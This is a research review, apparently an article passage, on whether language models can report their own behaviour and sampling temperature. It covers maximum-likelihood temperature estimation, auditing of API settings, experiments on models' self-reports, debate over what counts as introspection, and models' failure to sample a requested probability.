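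They also fine-tuned four open models on records of the models' own behaviour. They chose to measure how much more often a model affirms a behaviour when the affirming answer is "yes" than when it is "no", which differs between models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the correlation between the predicted and actual values rose from 0.46 to 0.93 on kinds of question that weren't in the training data. But training also changed the behaviour, by 0.27 on average for Llama and 0.05 for Gemma. The training records therefore no longer exactly matched the models' behaviour, so the researchers had to measure it again.

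The change in behaviour can also make a model look more self-aware than it is. On an evaluation of demographic bias, the correlation between Llama's self-description and its actual behaviour rose by 0.22 after training. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, because Llama had become more typical, so only the remaining 0.09 could reflect better self-knowledge.

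Blandfort and Pawar also repeated the training by Binder and colleagues. It raised Llama's accuracy on single prompts from 45.8 to 73.6 per cent, but the correlation between its general self-descriptions and its behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. They suggest that the answer to a single prompt is already present in the network's activations, so training only has to teach the model to report it. A rate across many situations isn't present in any single pass. If they are right, a model can learn to report its next-token distribution more easily than its general habits.

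### Clues in the input

The second observer can be a simple classifier instead of a language model. Singh and colleagues re-examined an experiment in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. Simple classifiers that saw only the words' initial vectors, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models or better, so success at this task may not show that a model can access its own activations. When Singh and colleagues derived the labels from a direction in the activations that didn't correspond to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

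They also questioned tests in which a model detects a concept vector that researchers added to its activations. They included a condition that changed only the prompt, telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B could distinguish runs with an added vector from normal runs, but they often reported an added vector in the prompt-only condition too. When "the text was manipulated" was offered as a separate answer, neither model could reliably tell an added vector from a changed prompt. The models may have detected that something was unusual without detecting that it came from their activations.

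Another way to rule out general knowledge is to train a model on random preferences, which it could not guess. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 invented characters. Each character gave randomly chosen weights to features of products such as flats or refrigerators, and the weights never appeared in the training text. The weights the trained models reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that governed their choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for versions without this training. However, the models might have stored the weights as facts during training instead of observing their own decisions.

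### What a null result can show

Finding no self-advantage doesn't prove that a model has no access to its probabilities, because a close enough twin has almost the same probabilities. Suppose the measured preferences of A and its twin have a correlation of 0.95, and A's answers are its own preferences plus enough unrelated noise to lower their correlation with those preferences to 0.25. The expected correlation between A's answers and the twin's preferences is then 0.25 × 0.95, or about 0.24, so the self-advantage is only about 0.01 even though A is reporting on itself. The differences between the OLMo copies were about that size, so they could include a faint signal of this kind. Using a less similar model could make the difference larger, but general differences between the models could then explain it.

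The test also has to use items on which models behave differently. On Wikipedia and news text, nearly every model in the study by Song and colleagues preferred the original word, so there was little individual behaviour to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that the share of reliable variation specific to a model was about 4 per cent for accuracy on exam questions and as much as 97 per cent for policy violations by AI agents. A failure to find self-knowledge is therefore much weaker evidence that models lack it when the test uses exam questions than when it uses policy violations.

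A prompt may also fail to bring out information that the model has. Binder and colleagues' models barely beat simple guessing until they were fine-tuned, so a study that used only prompts would have found nothing. Training might have created the ability instead of revealing it, although the calibration result suggests that at least the probabilities were already available. Song and colleagues' models also had to answer without reasoning first. Half of their prompts asked which sentence or word was better, or whether a sentence was acceptable, not what the model would produce or which word was likelier to come next.

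A sharper test would combine the two designs. Researchers could take two copies of a model that differ only in their random seed and train both to predict the outputs of one of them, using prompts on which the copies' measured probabilities differ most. If the copy predicting itself remained more accurate, its advantage would be hard to attribute to general knowledge or to differences between model families.

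## Estimating sampling temperature from text

Judging whether a model knows its own sampling temperature requires knowing how precisely anyone could estimate it from the text. A researcher can calculate this statistically, without a second model for comparison. Comșa and Shanahan point out that the temperature can affect a model's report only through the model's own earlier output. An observer who has that output and the network's logits therefore has all the information the model could use, so the precision of the observer's best estimate is a benchmark for the model's own guesses.

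### Matching observed and expected logits

A sampler picks tokens with low logits more often at higher temperatures, so an observer can estimate the temperature from the logits of the tokens in a text. The observer runs the network over the text and adds up the logits of the tokens that appear. For any candidate temperature, the observer can also calculate the average logit the sampler would pick at each position and add those up. The best estimate is the temperature at which the two totals are equal.

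Mikhaylovskiy (2026), in *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, derives this rule by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the temperature that makes the text as probable as possible. The log-probability of one observed token at temperature *T* is

log p = (observed logit) / *T* − log of the sum over all tokens *j* of exp(logit *j* / *T*)

Its rate of change as *T* rises is

(average logit at *T* − observed logit) / *T*²

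The text is most probable where these rates, added over all positions, come to zero. The factor 1/*T*² is the same everywhere and drops out, leaving

sum of observed logits = sum of average logits at *T*

The average logit falls steadily as *T* rises, so at most one temperature satisfies the equation, and a computer can find it by trial.

Suppose the network gives "summer", "autumn" and "winter" the logits 2, 1 and 0 at each of 15 positions, and the text contains nine "summer", four "autumn" and two "winter". The logits of the words in the text add up to 9 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 22. The expected total is 23.6 at *T* = 1 and 19.8 at *T* = 2, and it equals 22 at about *T* = 1.3, which is the estimate. If one "winter" had been "summer" instead, the observed total would be 24 and the estimate 0.94.

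Log-probabilities at *T* = 1 work as well as logits, because at each position the two differ only by a constant, which adds the same amount to both totals. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that the OpenAI API and vLLM, a widely used program for running models, typically return log-probabilities at *T* = 1 whatever temperature the sampler used. An observer therefore can't read the temperature from these values alone, but can estimate it by combining them with the tokens that appeared. The estimate needs the whole distribution, but services often return only its most likely tokens.

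The average surprisal of a text is a cruder indicator of temperature, since it also depends on the subject. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of consecutive numbers, which have much lower surprisal than random ones even if the sampler is the same. The maximum-likelihood estimate allows for this by comparing each token with the probabilities the network assigned at that position.

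### How precision grows with length

Physicists have studied the same calculation for thermometers. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) observes that temperature sampling has the mathematical form of the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability of each state of a physical system in thermal equilibrium. The negative logit takes the place of the state's energy. Aiache, Cavazzoni and colleagues (2026), in *From spectral structure to sensing limits in quantum thermometry*, give the information about temperature in one energy measurement as the variance of the energy divided by *T*⁴. For text, this becomes

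information per token = (variance of the logits at *T*) / *T*⁴

The variance is the average squared distance of the logits from their mean, weighted by the tokens' probabilities at *T*. The smallest standard error an unbiased estimate can have is one divided by the square root of the information summed over all tokens. For the logits 2, 1 and 0 at *T* = 1, the mean is 1.575 and the variance 0.424. After 200 tokens, the total information is 84.9 and the smallest standard error is about 0.11. After 15 tokens, roughly one sentence, it is 0.40.

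| True temperature | Information per token | Standard error, 15 tokens | Standard error, 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.54 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 1.34 | 0.37 |

An ideal observer given one sentence from this model could barely distinguish a temperature of 1 from 0.5 or 1.5. Halving the error in the temperature estimate requires four times as much text.

This is a toy case with three tokens and the same logits at every position. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, and the large number of unlikely ones can make a text much more informative. Aiache and colleagues find that an atom with one lowest state and many equally probable higher states is the best thermometer when the lowest state has probability one half. The equivalent for text would be a most likely token with a logit 10 above those of about 22,000 others. Its probability would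 be 0.92 at *T* = 0.8, 0.50 at *T* = 1 and 0.16 at *T* = 1.2, so a few tokens would distinguish these temperatures.

When the network gives one token nearly all the probability at every step, the text holds almost no information about *T*. If the most likely token has probability 0.9999 and one alternative has the rest, each token carries about a fiftieth as much information as in the toy case. A 200-token text would then have a 98 per cent chance of containing only the most likely tokens. This affects assistants because post-trained models often give one next word nearly all the probability in their own replies.

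Karvonen and colleagues studied whether a customer could verify that a company was running a model with the promised settings. In one test, they tried to distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in real models. For two models with 8 billion parameters, they could do so almost perfectly with at most a few thousand tokens, using a score that also drew on the sampler's random seed. That is a similar number of tokens to the toy case, where a difference of 0.1 reaches three standard errors after about 2,100 tokens. For a larger Qwen model running on a mixture of hardware, average surprisal could reliably detect the change, but the seed-based score couldn't.

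### Tests on generated text

Mikhaylovskiy tested the estimator on models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Phi, Granite and DeepSeek families, with up to 14 billion parameters. Each model wrote ten texts of 200 tokens at each of 25 temperatures, from 0.001 to 2.401 in steps of 0.1. Each text started from a single random token and was generated without top-k, top-p or any other decoding rule. When the logits came from the model that wrote the text, the estimate was close to the true temperature for most models over the middle of the range.

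At low temperatures, the estimates failed because different settings produced the same text. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and *T* = 0.1, a 200-token text has a 99 per cent chance of containing only "summer", and at *T* = 0.05 it would almost certainly be the same. The observed total is then at its maximum, so the equation's estimate falls to zero. Mikhaylovskiy suggests that some form of regularization, meaning an added assumption about which temperatures are plausible, might help.

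The estimates also differed systematically from the true values at high temperatures, and Mikhaylovskiy has no explanation for this. The information in a token falls steeply as *T* rises, so the estimates should scatter widely there, but scatter alone wouldn't obviously bias them in one direction.

### When another model supplies the logits

An observer often doesn't have the model that wrote the text. The estimator still works with another model's logits, but the temperature it gives is relative to that model. For example, if the writing model has logits of 2, 1 and 0 and runs at *T* = 1, and the observer's model gives the same tokens logits of 4, 2 and 0, the observer will find a temperature of about 2, because dividing the doubled logits by 2 reproduces the frequencies in the text. From the text alone, an observer can estimate only the ratio of logits to temperature, so they can't tell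 a confident model at a high temperature from a less confident model at a low one.

Mikhaylovskiy found that models in the Qwen, Llama and Granite families estimated the temperature of one another's texts reasonably well, and did better within a family. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to imitate its reasoning consistently overestimated other models' temperatures in many pairings. Mikhaylovskiy attributes this to the narrower distributions of fine-tuned models. Doubling a model's logits would have the same effect. For some pairs, plotting estimated against true temperature gave an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Other pairs, often involving Gemma or Phi models, showed little or no relation between the two. Base models were slightly better estimators than fine-tuned ones, larger models were slightly better than smaller ones, and the base version of Qwen3 14B was the best.

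Companies that check AI services face the same ambiguity, because an unusual temperature could look like a substituted model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test of whether a service is running the model it claims to run. The test first fits the temperature to a batch of the service's responses, then checks whether too many of them are improbable under the claimed model. Karvonen and colleagues showed that changing the temperature can also hide a substitution. They adjusted the temperature of a lower-precision version of Llama 3.1 8B until its average surprisal matched the original's, and a detector based on average surprisal then did little better than chance.

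### The temperature of human writing

The same equation gives a temperature, relative to a chosen model, for any text, even text written by a person rather than sampled from a model. Mikhaylovskiy used the base version of Qwen3 14B to estimate this temperature for 300 texts from each of nine collections.

| Collection | Mean temperature | Standard deviation between texts |
|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.10 | 0.10 |
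| News (AG News) | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 1.09 | 0.10 |
| Wikipedia (WikiText) | 1.06 | 0.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 1.02 | 0.04 |
| Poetry | 1.01 | 0.10 |
| Conversations with assistants (HH RLHF) | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Python code | 0.92 | 0.15 |

Pretraining should produce values near 1, since it fits the network's distribution at *T* = 1 to human text. Mikhaylovskiy interprets the differences as a measure of how much freedom each kind of writing needs, with jokes needing a flatter distribution and code a sharper one. But mathematics problems and news had estimated temperatures almost as high as jokes, though neither is usually considered creative. The model's errors could also produce the pattern, because a model that is slightly overconfident about news would yield an estimated temperature above 1 for it.

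With 300 texts of each kind, the gap between the average estimates for jokes and code is far larger than sampling error. But individual texts vary so much that the estimate for one text is weak evidence of what kind of text it is. An estimate of 1.0, for example, would be unremarkable for a joke, a poem or a Python program, and also for text that a model had generated at the default setting.

### What top-k and top-p leave behind

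Top-k and top-p sampling remove unlikely tokens completely, so an observer with the model's probability distributions can look for tokens that would be expected to appear but don't. If a text contains a token that ranked 37th at its position, k must have been at least 37. The top-p threshold must be higher than the combined probability of the tokens ranked above any observed token.

A token's absence from any one position is weaker evidence, but the evidence accumulates quickly. In the season example at *T* = 1 without truncation, the chance that "winter" does not appear is 91 per cent at each position, 24 per cent over 15 positions and less than 1 per cent over 50.

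An observer who ignores truncation will get the temperature wrong. If the sampler runs at *T* = 1 with *k* = 2, "winter" never appears and the maximum-likelihood estimate settles at about 0.7. A longer text only narrows the confidence interval around this wrong value. To avoid this, the observer would have to estimate the temperature and the cut-off together.

### Repeated answers to one prompt

An observer who can't see the model's output distributions can learn more from many replies to the same prompt than from one long text. Every position in a long text has a different distribution, and the observer sees only one draw from each, so if a token doesn't appear, the observer can't tell whether it was ever likely. The first tokens of replies to the same prompt all come from the same distribution, so the observer can count how often each token appears there and notice which ones never do.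 The observer can also choose a prompt with many reasonable answers, which avoids the near-certain tokens that make up much of ordinary text.

Two papers used repeated queries to recover decoding settings. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna et al., 2023) identified the decoding method and estimated its settings for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo, using settings the researchers had chosen themselves. The method assumed that the observer could obtain some of the model's underlying probabilities. *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (Ippolito, Carlini et al., 2023) compared prompts with different numbers of plausible answers. If the prompts led to very different estimates of *k*, the service couldn't be using top-k.

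Ippolito and colleagues estimated a top-p of 0.81 for the ChatGPT of that winter but could not verify it. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, it gave only 14 of the 20 possible results. Their estimate from the die prompt used 115 replies, and in that many rolls of a fair die, any given face has only a 0.3 per cent chance of never appearing. Chance therefore can't explain six missing faces, but either truncation or a network that gave those numbers almost no probability could. The researchers add that a service could also appear to truncate if it reused stored answers or sent requests to several different models.

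A local copy of the model helps to separate these causes. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that takes one response per prompt from a service and ranks it among many responses from the local copy. If the service matches the copy, every rank should be equally common. In experiments with Gemma and Llama models, the test was more reliable than two alternatives at detecting a range of changes in temperature and top-p from a default of temperature 0.5 and no truncation.

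Repeated sampling also helps estimate low temperatures, for which a single text is not enough. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, studied the small variation from batching and rounding that remains when a user sets the temperature to zero. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano 200 questions 100 times each and recorded the share of replies to each question that matched the most common one. They then ran a small reference model at known temperatures and looked for the temperature that gave the most similar shares.

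For GPT-4.1 nano, the best-matching temperature was 0.05 with one reference model and 0.10 with another, and the reported estimate was their average, 0.075. The twofold difference between the reference models is another result of not knowing the logits. Tests with only 30 questions gave estimates of 0.065 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for xAI's Grok 3 mini and zero for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which gave identical answers every time. These figures describe how much the replies varied, although the sampler's temperature was set to zero in every case.

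## What models say about their own temperature

Unlike the ideal observer, an assistant in a chat window has no access to its token probabilities, so it has to judge its temperature from the conversation and its general knowledge of how temperature affects writing. Researchers who asked models from Google and OpenAI about their own temperature got very different results depending on how they asked.

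### Gemini's answers

In late 2024, Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, whether its temperature was low or high. They did not ask for a number because the permitted range differs between providers. Gemini 1.0 Pro's temperature could range from 0 to 2, with a default of 1, and they used 0.5 as the low setting and 1.5 as the high one. They chose this model over the newer Gemini 1.5 Pro because the older model's output varied more with temperature.

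The researchers first asked the model, at the default setting, to estimate its sampling temperature. It usually denied having one, although it acknowledged that "traditional language models" did. In some replies it confused the setting with body temperature. These replies show a gap in the model's general knowledge about itself, but they are not evidence of whether it could infer a temperature from text.

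The second prompt told the model that it was a language model and had a sampling temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, it listed the typical signs of high and low settings and estimated that its own was "relatively low", citing the consistency of its recent responses. The printed exchange contains no earlier responses, so the model was either judging the explanation it had just written or guessing. At 1.5, it rambled, denied having the parameter and never gave an estimate.

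The third prompt asked the model to write a short sentence about elephants, reflect in a short paragraph on whether its temperature was high or low "given the sentence you wrote", and finish with the word HIGH or LOW. At a temperature of 0.5, the model wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth, called the sentence simple and factual, and answered LOW. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains "for love hidden in quivering scents", cited its unconventional imagery, and answered HIGH.

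Both answers were correct, but guessing by coin toss would get both right a quarter of the time. Comșa and Shanahan picked these replies as illustrations and did not measure a success rate. They say the model's judgement was not always accurate and its replies varied a lot, especially at the high setting. The examples do show clearly how a model could reach a correct answer. The high temperature made unlikely words more common, those words made the sentence odd, and the model inferred a high temperature from the oddness.

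### GPT-4's guesses about its own stories

In a comment thread, Lovre, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, described a small, informal test of GPT-4. He had the model write 200 stories, each at a temperature drawn at random between 0.5 and 1.5, and then asked it to guess the temperature of each one. He sampled the guesses at a temperature of 1 and did not explain to the model what temperature was.

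The correlation between the true and guessed temperatures was about 0.62. In Lovre's comparison of pairs of stories, GPT-4 gave the higher guess to the story with the higher temperature 73 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. This rose to 83 per cent for pairs whose true temperatures were more than 0.3 apart. Chance would give 50 per cent in both cases.

A correlation of 0.62 leaves a lot of error. Guessing 1.0 for every story would give a root-mean-square error of 0.29, and GPT-4's guesses, even after the best straight-line correction, would only reduce this to about 0.23. An ideal observer reading 200 tokens from the three-season model would reach a correlation of roughly 0.9 over the same range, but GPT-4's real distributions are very different from that toy model, so the gap is only suggestive.

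Lovre limited the range to temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5. Below 0.5, the stories were nearly the same as at temperature 0. Above 1.5, GPT-4 often produced unrelated words, foreign characters and fragments of code, which would have made the task too easy. Another commenter was surprised to see any signal, because training on human feedback had made GPT-4's output much less varied, but thought that temperatures as high as 1.5 might restore some of that variety.

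The result shows that GPT-4 could use some of the clues in the stories. It doesn't show that GPT-4 had special knowledge of its own settings, because Lovre didn't ask another model to read the same stories. He also wanted to compare GPT-4 with human readers but never did.

### Requested style against actual temperature

In Lovre's test, any systematic difference between the stories came from the temperature. A model that equates strange writing with a high temperature could do well on that test but fail when something else makes the writing strange. Song and colleagues, in the paper with the thermometer example, separated strangeness from temperature by asking directly for strange writing.

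They reused the elephant prompt but varied the type of sentence requested (factual, "crazy" or unspecified) and its subject (elephants, unicorns or murlocs, which are creatures from the video game *World of Warcraft*). They used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash because the Gemini models from the original study were no longer available. They ran each of the nine prompts three times at every temperature from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, for 567 replies per model.

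All four models nearly always answered HIGH when asked for a crazy sentence and LOW when asked for a factual one, whatever the temperature. The sentence's subject had a smaller effect, but three of the four answered HIGH more often for a fictional creature than for an elephant.

The second experiment compared models' reports about themselves with judgements about other models' text. Song and colleagues kept the sentences written at temperatures up to 0.5 or from 1.5 upwards. They showed each sentence to all four models, with the requested style and subject, and asked whether the writer's temperature was high or low. They measured the accuracy of the writer's own report, of the same model reading the sentence afresh, and of a different model, and none was more accurate than chance. Models were no better at reporting their own temperature than other models were at inferring it, and no better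 at judging their own text than another model's.

The experiment's design explains part of the low accuracy. Each prompt appeared equally often at low and high temperatures, so a model that always answers HIGH for crazy sentences and LOW for factual ones is right exactly half the time on both kinds. Even perfect answers on the neutral prompts would raise its overall accuracy to only 67 per cent. The chance-level scores therefore mostly reflect the style effect and are not a separate finding.

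The comparison between self-reports and outside judgements was also slightly uneven. The writer produced its report in the same reply as the sentence, so at the same temperature, which could be as high as 2, while the judges always answered at temperature 0. High temperatures add noise to the report, which could have hidden a small advantage for self-reports. A large advantage, such as a direct reading of the temperature would give, should still have shown up.

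### Missing information, poor inference or a poor question

A model could fail this task because the sentence contains too little information about temperature, because the model draws the wrong conclusion from it, or because the prompt doesn't elicit a conclusion the model could reach.

The table shows how much the information a text carries about its temperature can vary. It gives results for an ideal observer who knows the network's distribution and has to say whether a text came from a temperature of 0.5 or 1.5, when both are equally likely. The first network is the three-season model, and the second is the near-certain one, which gives its top token a probability of 0.9999 at *T* = 1.

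| Length of text | Best possible accuracy, three seasons | Best possible accuracy, near-certain network |
|---|---|---|
| 15 tokens | 93% | 52% |
| 200 tokens | Nearly 100% | 67% |
| 2,000 tokens | Nearly 100% | 99% |

A sentence about elephants probably lies between these extremes. It can begin in many ways, but the next word after "Elephants are the largest land" is hardly in doubt. One sentence might therefore give plenty of evidence about the temperature or almost none, depending on the model. Song and colleagues didn't calculate how well an ideal observer could have judged the temperature from their sentences, and outsiders don't have the full logits of these closed models. The study also left out replies without a valid HIGH or LOW. Badly garbled replies would be the most likely to lack one, so the exclusion may have removed some of the clearest evidence of a high temperature.

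Missing information can't explain the style effect, though. If a sentence carries no information about the temperature, the sensible response is to give much the same answer for every style. Instead, at every temperature, the models confidently gave opposite answers for crazy and factual sentences, so they were wrongly inferring the temperature from the text.

The mistake was to compare the sentence with ordinary writing instead of with what the model was likely to write given the prompt. Under the plain season prompt, "winter" is an unlikely word, so it is evidence of a high temperature. But if the prompt asks for an unusual choice, the network might give "winter" a logit of 2 and "summer" a logit of 0. "Winter" is then the most likely word, and it is 1.7 times as likely at temperature 0.5 as at 2, so it is weak evidence of the lower temperature. Likewise, if the user asks for a wild sentence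 about murlocs, a model should write one at any temperature.

A person reading the sentence would need to know the model's habits to make this correction. Those habits are encoded in the model's weights, but the model has to apply them to text it has already written, so it again faces the difficulty of recovering an earlier prediction. A general belief that high temperature means creative writing is much easier to apply, and it happens to work when the prompt stays the same, as it did in Lovre's test.

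The wording of the question probably makes the models' answers less accurate. HIGH and LOW have no agreed boundary, and the prompt doesn't give the range or the default. A model could have a rough sense of which of two texts came from the higher setting and still answer LOW for both. Measures based on ranking, such as Lovre's comparison of pairs, avoid this problem, and he later suggested showing the model two stories and asking which one had the higher temperature. The phrase "given the sentence you wrote" also directs the model to the sentence alone, when it should be weighing the sentence against the request. These experiments don't show how much better a model would do if the prompt explained how to make that comparison, gave the range and included a few labelled examples.

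An open model would provide stronger evidence because anyone can compute its logits. A researcher could generate texts from the same prompt at known temperatures, then compare the ideal estimator's estimate of each text's temperature with the model's own. If only the estimator did well, the texts contained enough information to infer the temperature and the model failed to use it. If both did badly, the texts were too short or too predictable to reveal the temperature.

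### Does working out the temperature count as introspection?

The two research groups also disagree about what a correct answer would have meant. Under Comșa and Shanahan's "lightweight" definition, a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. The link can run through the model's own text.

Comșa and Shanahan's definition does exclude some reports. In another example, they asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it can't do. They conclude that this account most plausibly imitates how human writers describe their work and has no relevant causal link to what the network did. Temperature suits their purpose better because people have no sampling temperature, so the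 model can't simply copy human reports about it.

Song and colleagues argue for a stricter definition of introspection, which requires a model to have privileged access to information about itself compared with an outsider who uses no more computation. Running on slower hardware doesn't count as using more computation. They allow a further restriction to exclude trivial cases, such as reading off the value of a single neuron. On this definition, a model that infers its temperature from its own sentence isn't introspecting, because anyone could prompt it and judge the sentence with no more computation.

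Their main argument is practical. Developers would like models to introspect because it could replace external checks on what a model is doing. A report that an outside evaluator could produce by the same method doesn't offer that benefit, however accurate it is.

Comșa and Shanahan have two good replies. The first is that some writers in the philosophy of mind think people know their own minds much as they know other people's, by applying a theory of how minds work to their own behaviour. If that is right, a test that requires privileged access might exclude much of what people call introspection. Comșa and Shanahan take no position on human introspection, but they don't want a definition for machines to depend on a disputed claim about it. Their second reply is that the reasoning could take place in a hidden monologue, as it does in models that reason before answering. An outsider would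 then see only the final report, not the text the model based it on.

Song and colleagues answer the second point by arguing that even if the model generated the text privately, a third party could prompt the model, get a comparable text and judge its temperature. Seeing the hidden monologue would save the outsider some work, but the monologue wouldn't give the model any information that the outsider couldn't get. This seems right for temperature, since every text sampled at one setting is evidence of that setting. It would be less convincing for a fact about one particular hidden monologue, which a new sample might not reproduce.

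Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that the temperature example doesn't meet even the lightweight standard. She compares it to asking people to write a paragraph about elephants and then judge from the paragraph whether they had been anxious or confident. They might often be right, and their state of mind might have shaped the paragraph, but they would be interpreting their past behaviour. Comșa and Shanahan model their account on the liberal one proposed by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish. Zakharova points out that Kammerer and Frankish say scientists who apply a theory to data about their own behaviour are not introspecting. Gemini's reasoning about its elephant sentence seems very similar.

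Zakharova also questions whose state the report describes. According to a well-known view in philosophy, people can mistake boredom for hunger, but they can't feel hunger through introspection and wonder whether it is someone else's. When a model infers a high temperature from a strange sentence, it still makes sense to ask whether the temperature was its own, because the model would reason the same way about another system's sentence. Zakharova suggests testing whether models judge their own output better than other models' output, which is essentially the comparison that Song and colleagues ran.

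She also argues that current models have no persistent subject that could introspect, because only the written record of a conversation carries over from one step to the next. Comșa and Shanahan anticipate part of this objection. They note that one model could take over another's conversation and behave as if it had written it, so they asked for the sentence and the report within a single reply, which they treat as the work of one entity. The objection is hard to settle by experiment, because it would apply equally to a model that reported its temperature perfectly. Her point about whose state the report describes matters more in practice, since a user can paste in any text and get the same kind of report.

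*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which adds concepts to a model's activations, counts a report as introspective only if the internal state it describes influences the report without passing through the model's sampled outputs. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses the same method and criterion, and states explicitly that inferring an unusual internal state from oddities in earlier output doesn't count. A model can infer its temperature only from sampled tokens, so such an inference can't meet this criterion.

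This limits what the temperature experiments can show about introspection in general. The models that Song and colleagues tested had no internal reading of their temperature, so it was to be expected that they did no better than a fresh reading by the same model. The comparison between a model reading its own text and a different model reading it was more informative. Mikhaylovskiy's estimator worked better when the model that wrote the text and the model reading it came from the same family. A model that could use its own distribution when reading its own text would do better than a different model. Song and colleagues found no sign of this, but because every score was at chance, their test would have had trouble detecting a small advantage.

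Temperature can affect the network's states in one indirect way, because the entropy of later predictions can drift as randomly chosen words accumulate in the text. This drift also depends entirely on the words, so any copy of the network that read them would show it.

Someone who only wants to know the temperature cares more about whether the answer is accurate than about which definition is right. When asking for a crazy sentence is enough to make a model answer HIGH at temperature 0, the request caused the report, not the temperature, so the report fails both the lightweight and the strict definition.

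### Testing newer models

The models in these experiments were old by late 2026, and several developers have since removed the temperature setting that the experiments relied on. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of the 205 models in its catalogue offer no control over temperature. Of these, 27 are from OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 families, which reject the parameter. Five are Anthropic models, from Opus 4.7 onwards, which either reject it or silently ignore it. The other is a Google model that also ignores it.

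Silently ignoring the parameter is the riskier behaviour for an experimenter. A researcher repeating the tests on such a model could request a temperature of 2, receive text sampled at the provider's own setting, and mark an accurate answer of LOW as wrong.

Open reasoning models don't have this problem if the researcher runs the sampler. They could also provide much longer texts, since they may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering. An ideal observer reaches 99 per cent accuracy after 2,000 tokens even for the near-certain network in the table. Longer texts alone wouldn't correct the tendency to mistake style for temperature, so the experiment would still need prompts that vary the two separately.

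Comșa and Shanahan suggest another approach, in which a model combines written reasoning with tools such as a Python program. They point to a method that estimates uncertainty from the agreement among several sampled answers. A model with a tool for sampling its own replies could estimate its temperature from repeated answers to one prompt, as an outside auditor could. Song and colleagues wouldn't call this introspection, since the auditor could run the same program with the same amount of computation, but the estimate would be based on the sampler's actual behaviour and not on how creative a sentence sounds.

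## Whether models can randomize on request

People sometimes ask an assistant to flip a coin, pick a raffle winner or vary its answers. If someone asks for heads 70 per cent of the time, a model that answers at once and has no outside source of randomness can comply only if it gives the token "heads" a probability of 0.7 and the sampler leaves that probability unchanged. This is the reverse of a probability self-report, because the model has to turn a number in the text into a probability in the network.

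Because temperature reshapes the distribution before the draw, a network that sets "heads" to exactly 0.7 produces the right share only at *T* = 1:

| Temperature | Share of heads if the network gives 0.7 | Probability the network would need for 70 per cent heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | None works |
| 0.5 | 84% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.70 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.84 |

Anyone who knows the temperature can easily calculate the correction in the last column. The network doesn't receive the temperature, and models guess it badly from their own text, so a model can't correct for it unless the prompt states it. Top-p causes a similar problem. If someone asks for heads 96 per cent of the time and top-p is 0.95, a network that gives heads a probability of exactly 96 per cent will never produce tails, because "heads" alone reaches the threshold.

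### One answer per request

The cleanest test sends the same request many times in separate conversations, so that no reply can be influenced by the others. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to return 1 with a stated probability and 0 otherwise, with 100 calls for each probability. When the stated probability was 45 per cent, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 1 in 2 per cent of calls. It almost always returned 0 when the stated probability was below one half and 1 when it was above. The seven other models they tested did the same.

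Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, had almost no effect. If the answer had depended only on sampling the final token, and "1" had a probability of 2 per cent at *T* = 1, that probability would have risen to about 12 per cent at *T* = 2. Either the network gave "1" a probability much lower than 2 per cent, or the model's reasoning had already determined the answer.

Changing the requested probability from 49 to 51 per cent reversed the models' answers, so they weren't ignoring the number. When the odds were equal, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "sun" much more often than "moon" and "human" much more often than "alien". But when Yang and Zhang listed the preferred word first and gave it a probability of 49 per cent, Gemini never chose it. The models responded as if asked which outcome was more likely, which amounts to greedy decoding of the distribution in the prompt.

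In another test, a fragment of genetic material matched genes A and B equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments had been assigned to A and 1,500 to B. All five models calculated that they should answer A 40 per cent of the time, but almost never answered A.

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 15 probability distributions. They used a temperature of 1 and no top-p truncation, so the sampler did not cause any errors. They sent 1,000 separate requests per distribution and counted a model as failing if a deviation as large as the one observed would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time.

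Ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Meta's Llama 4 Scout passed on one, a coin with a 0.7 chance of landing on 1. On the same coin, six models missed the target frequency by 31 or 32 percentage points. A model that always answered 1 would miss by about 30, and chance variation in the comparison sample can account for the rest. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature to 0.2 made no real difference to its error, and raising it to 1.2 reduced the error only to 21 points.

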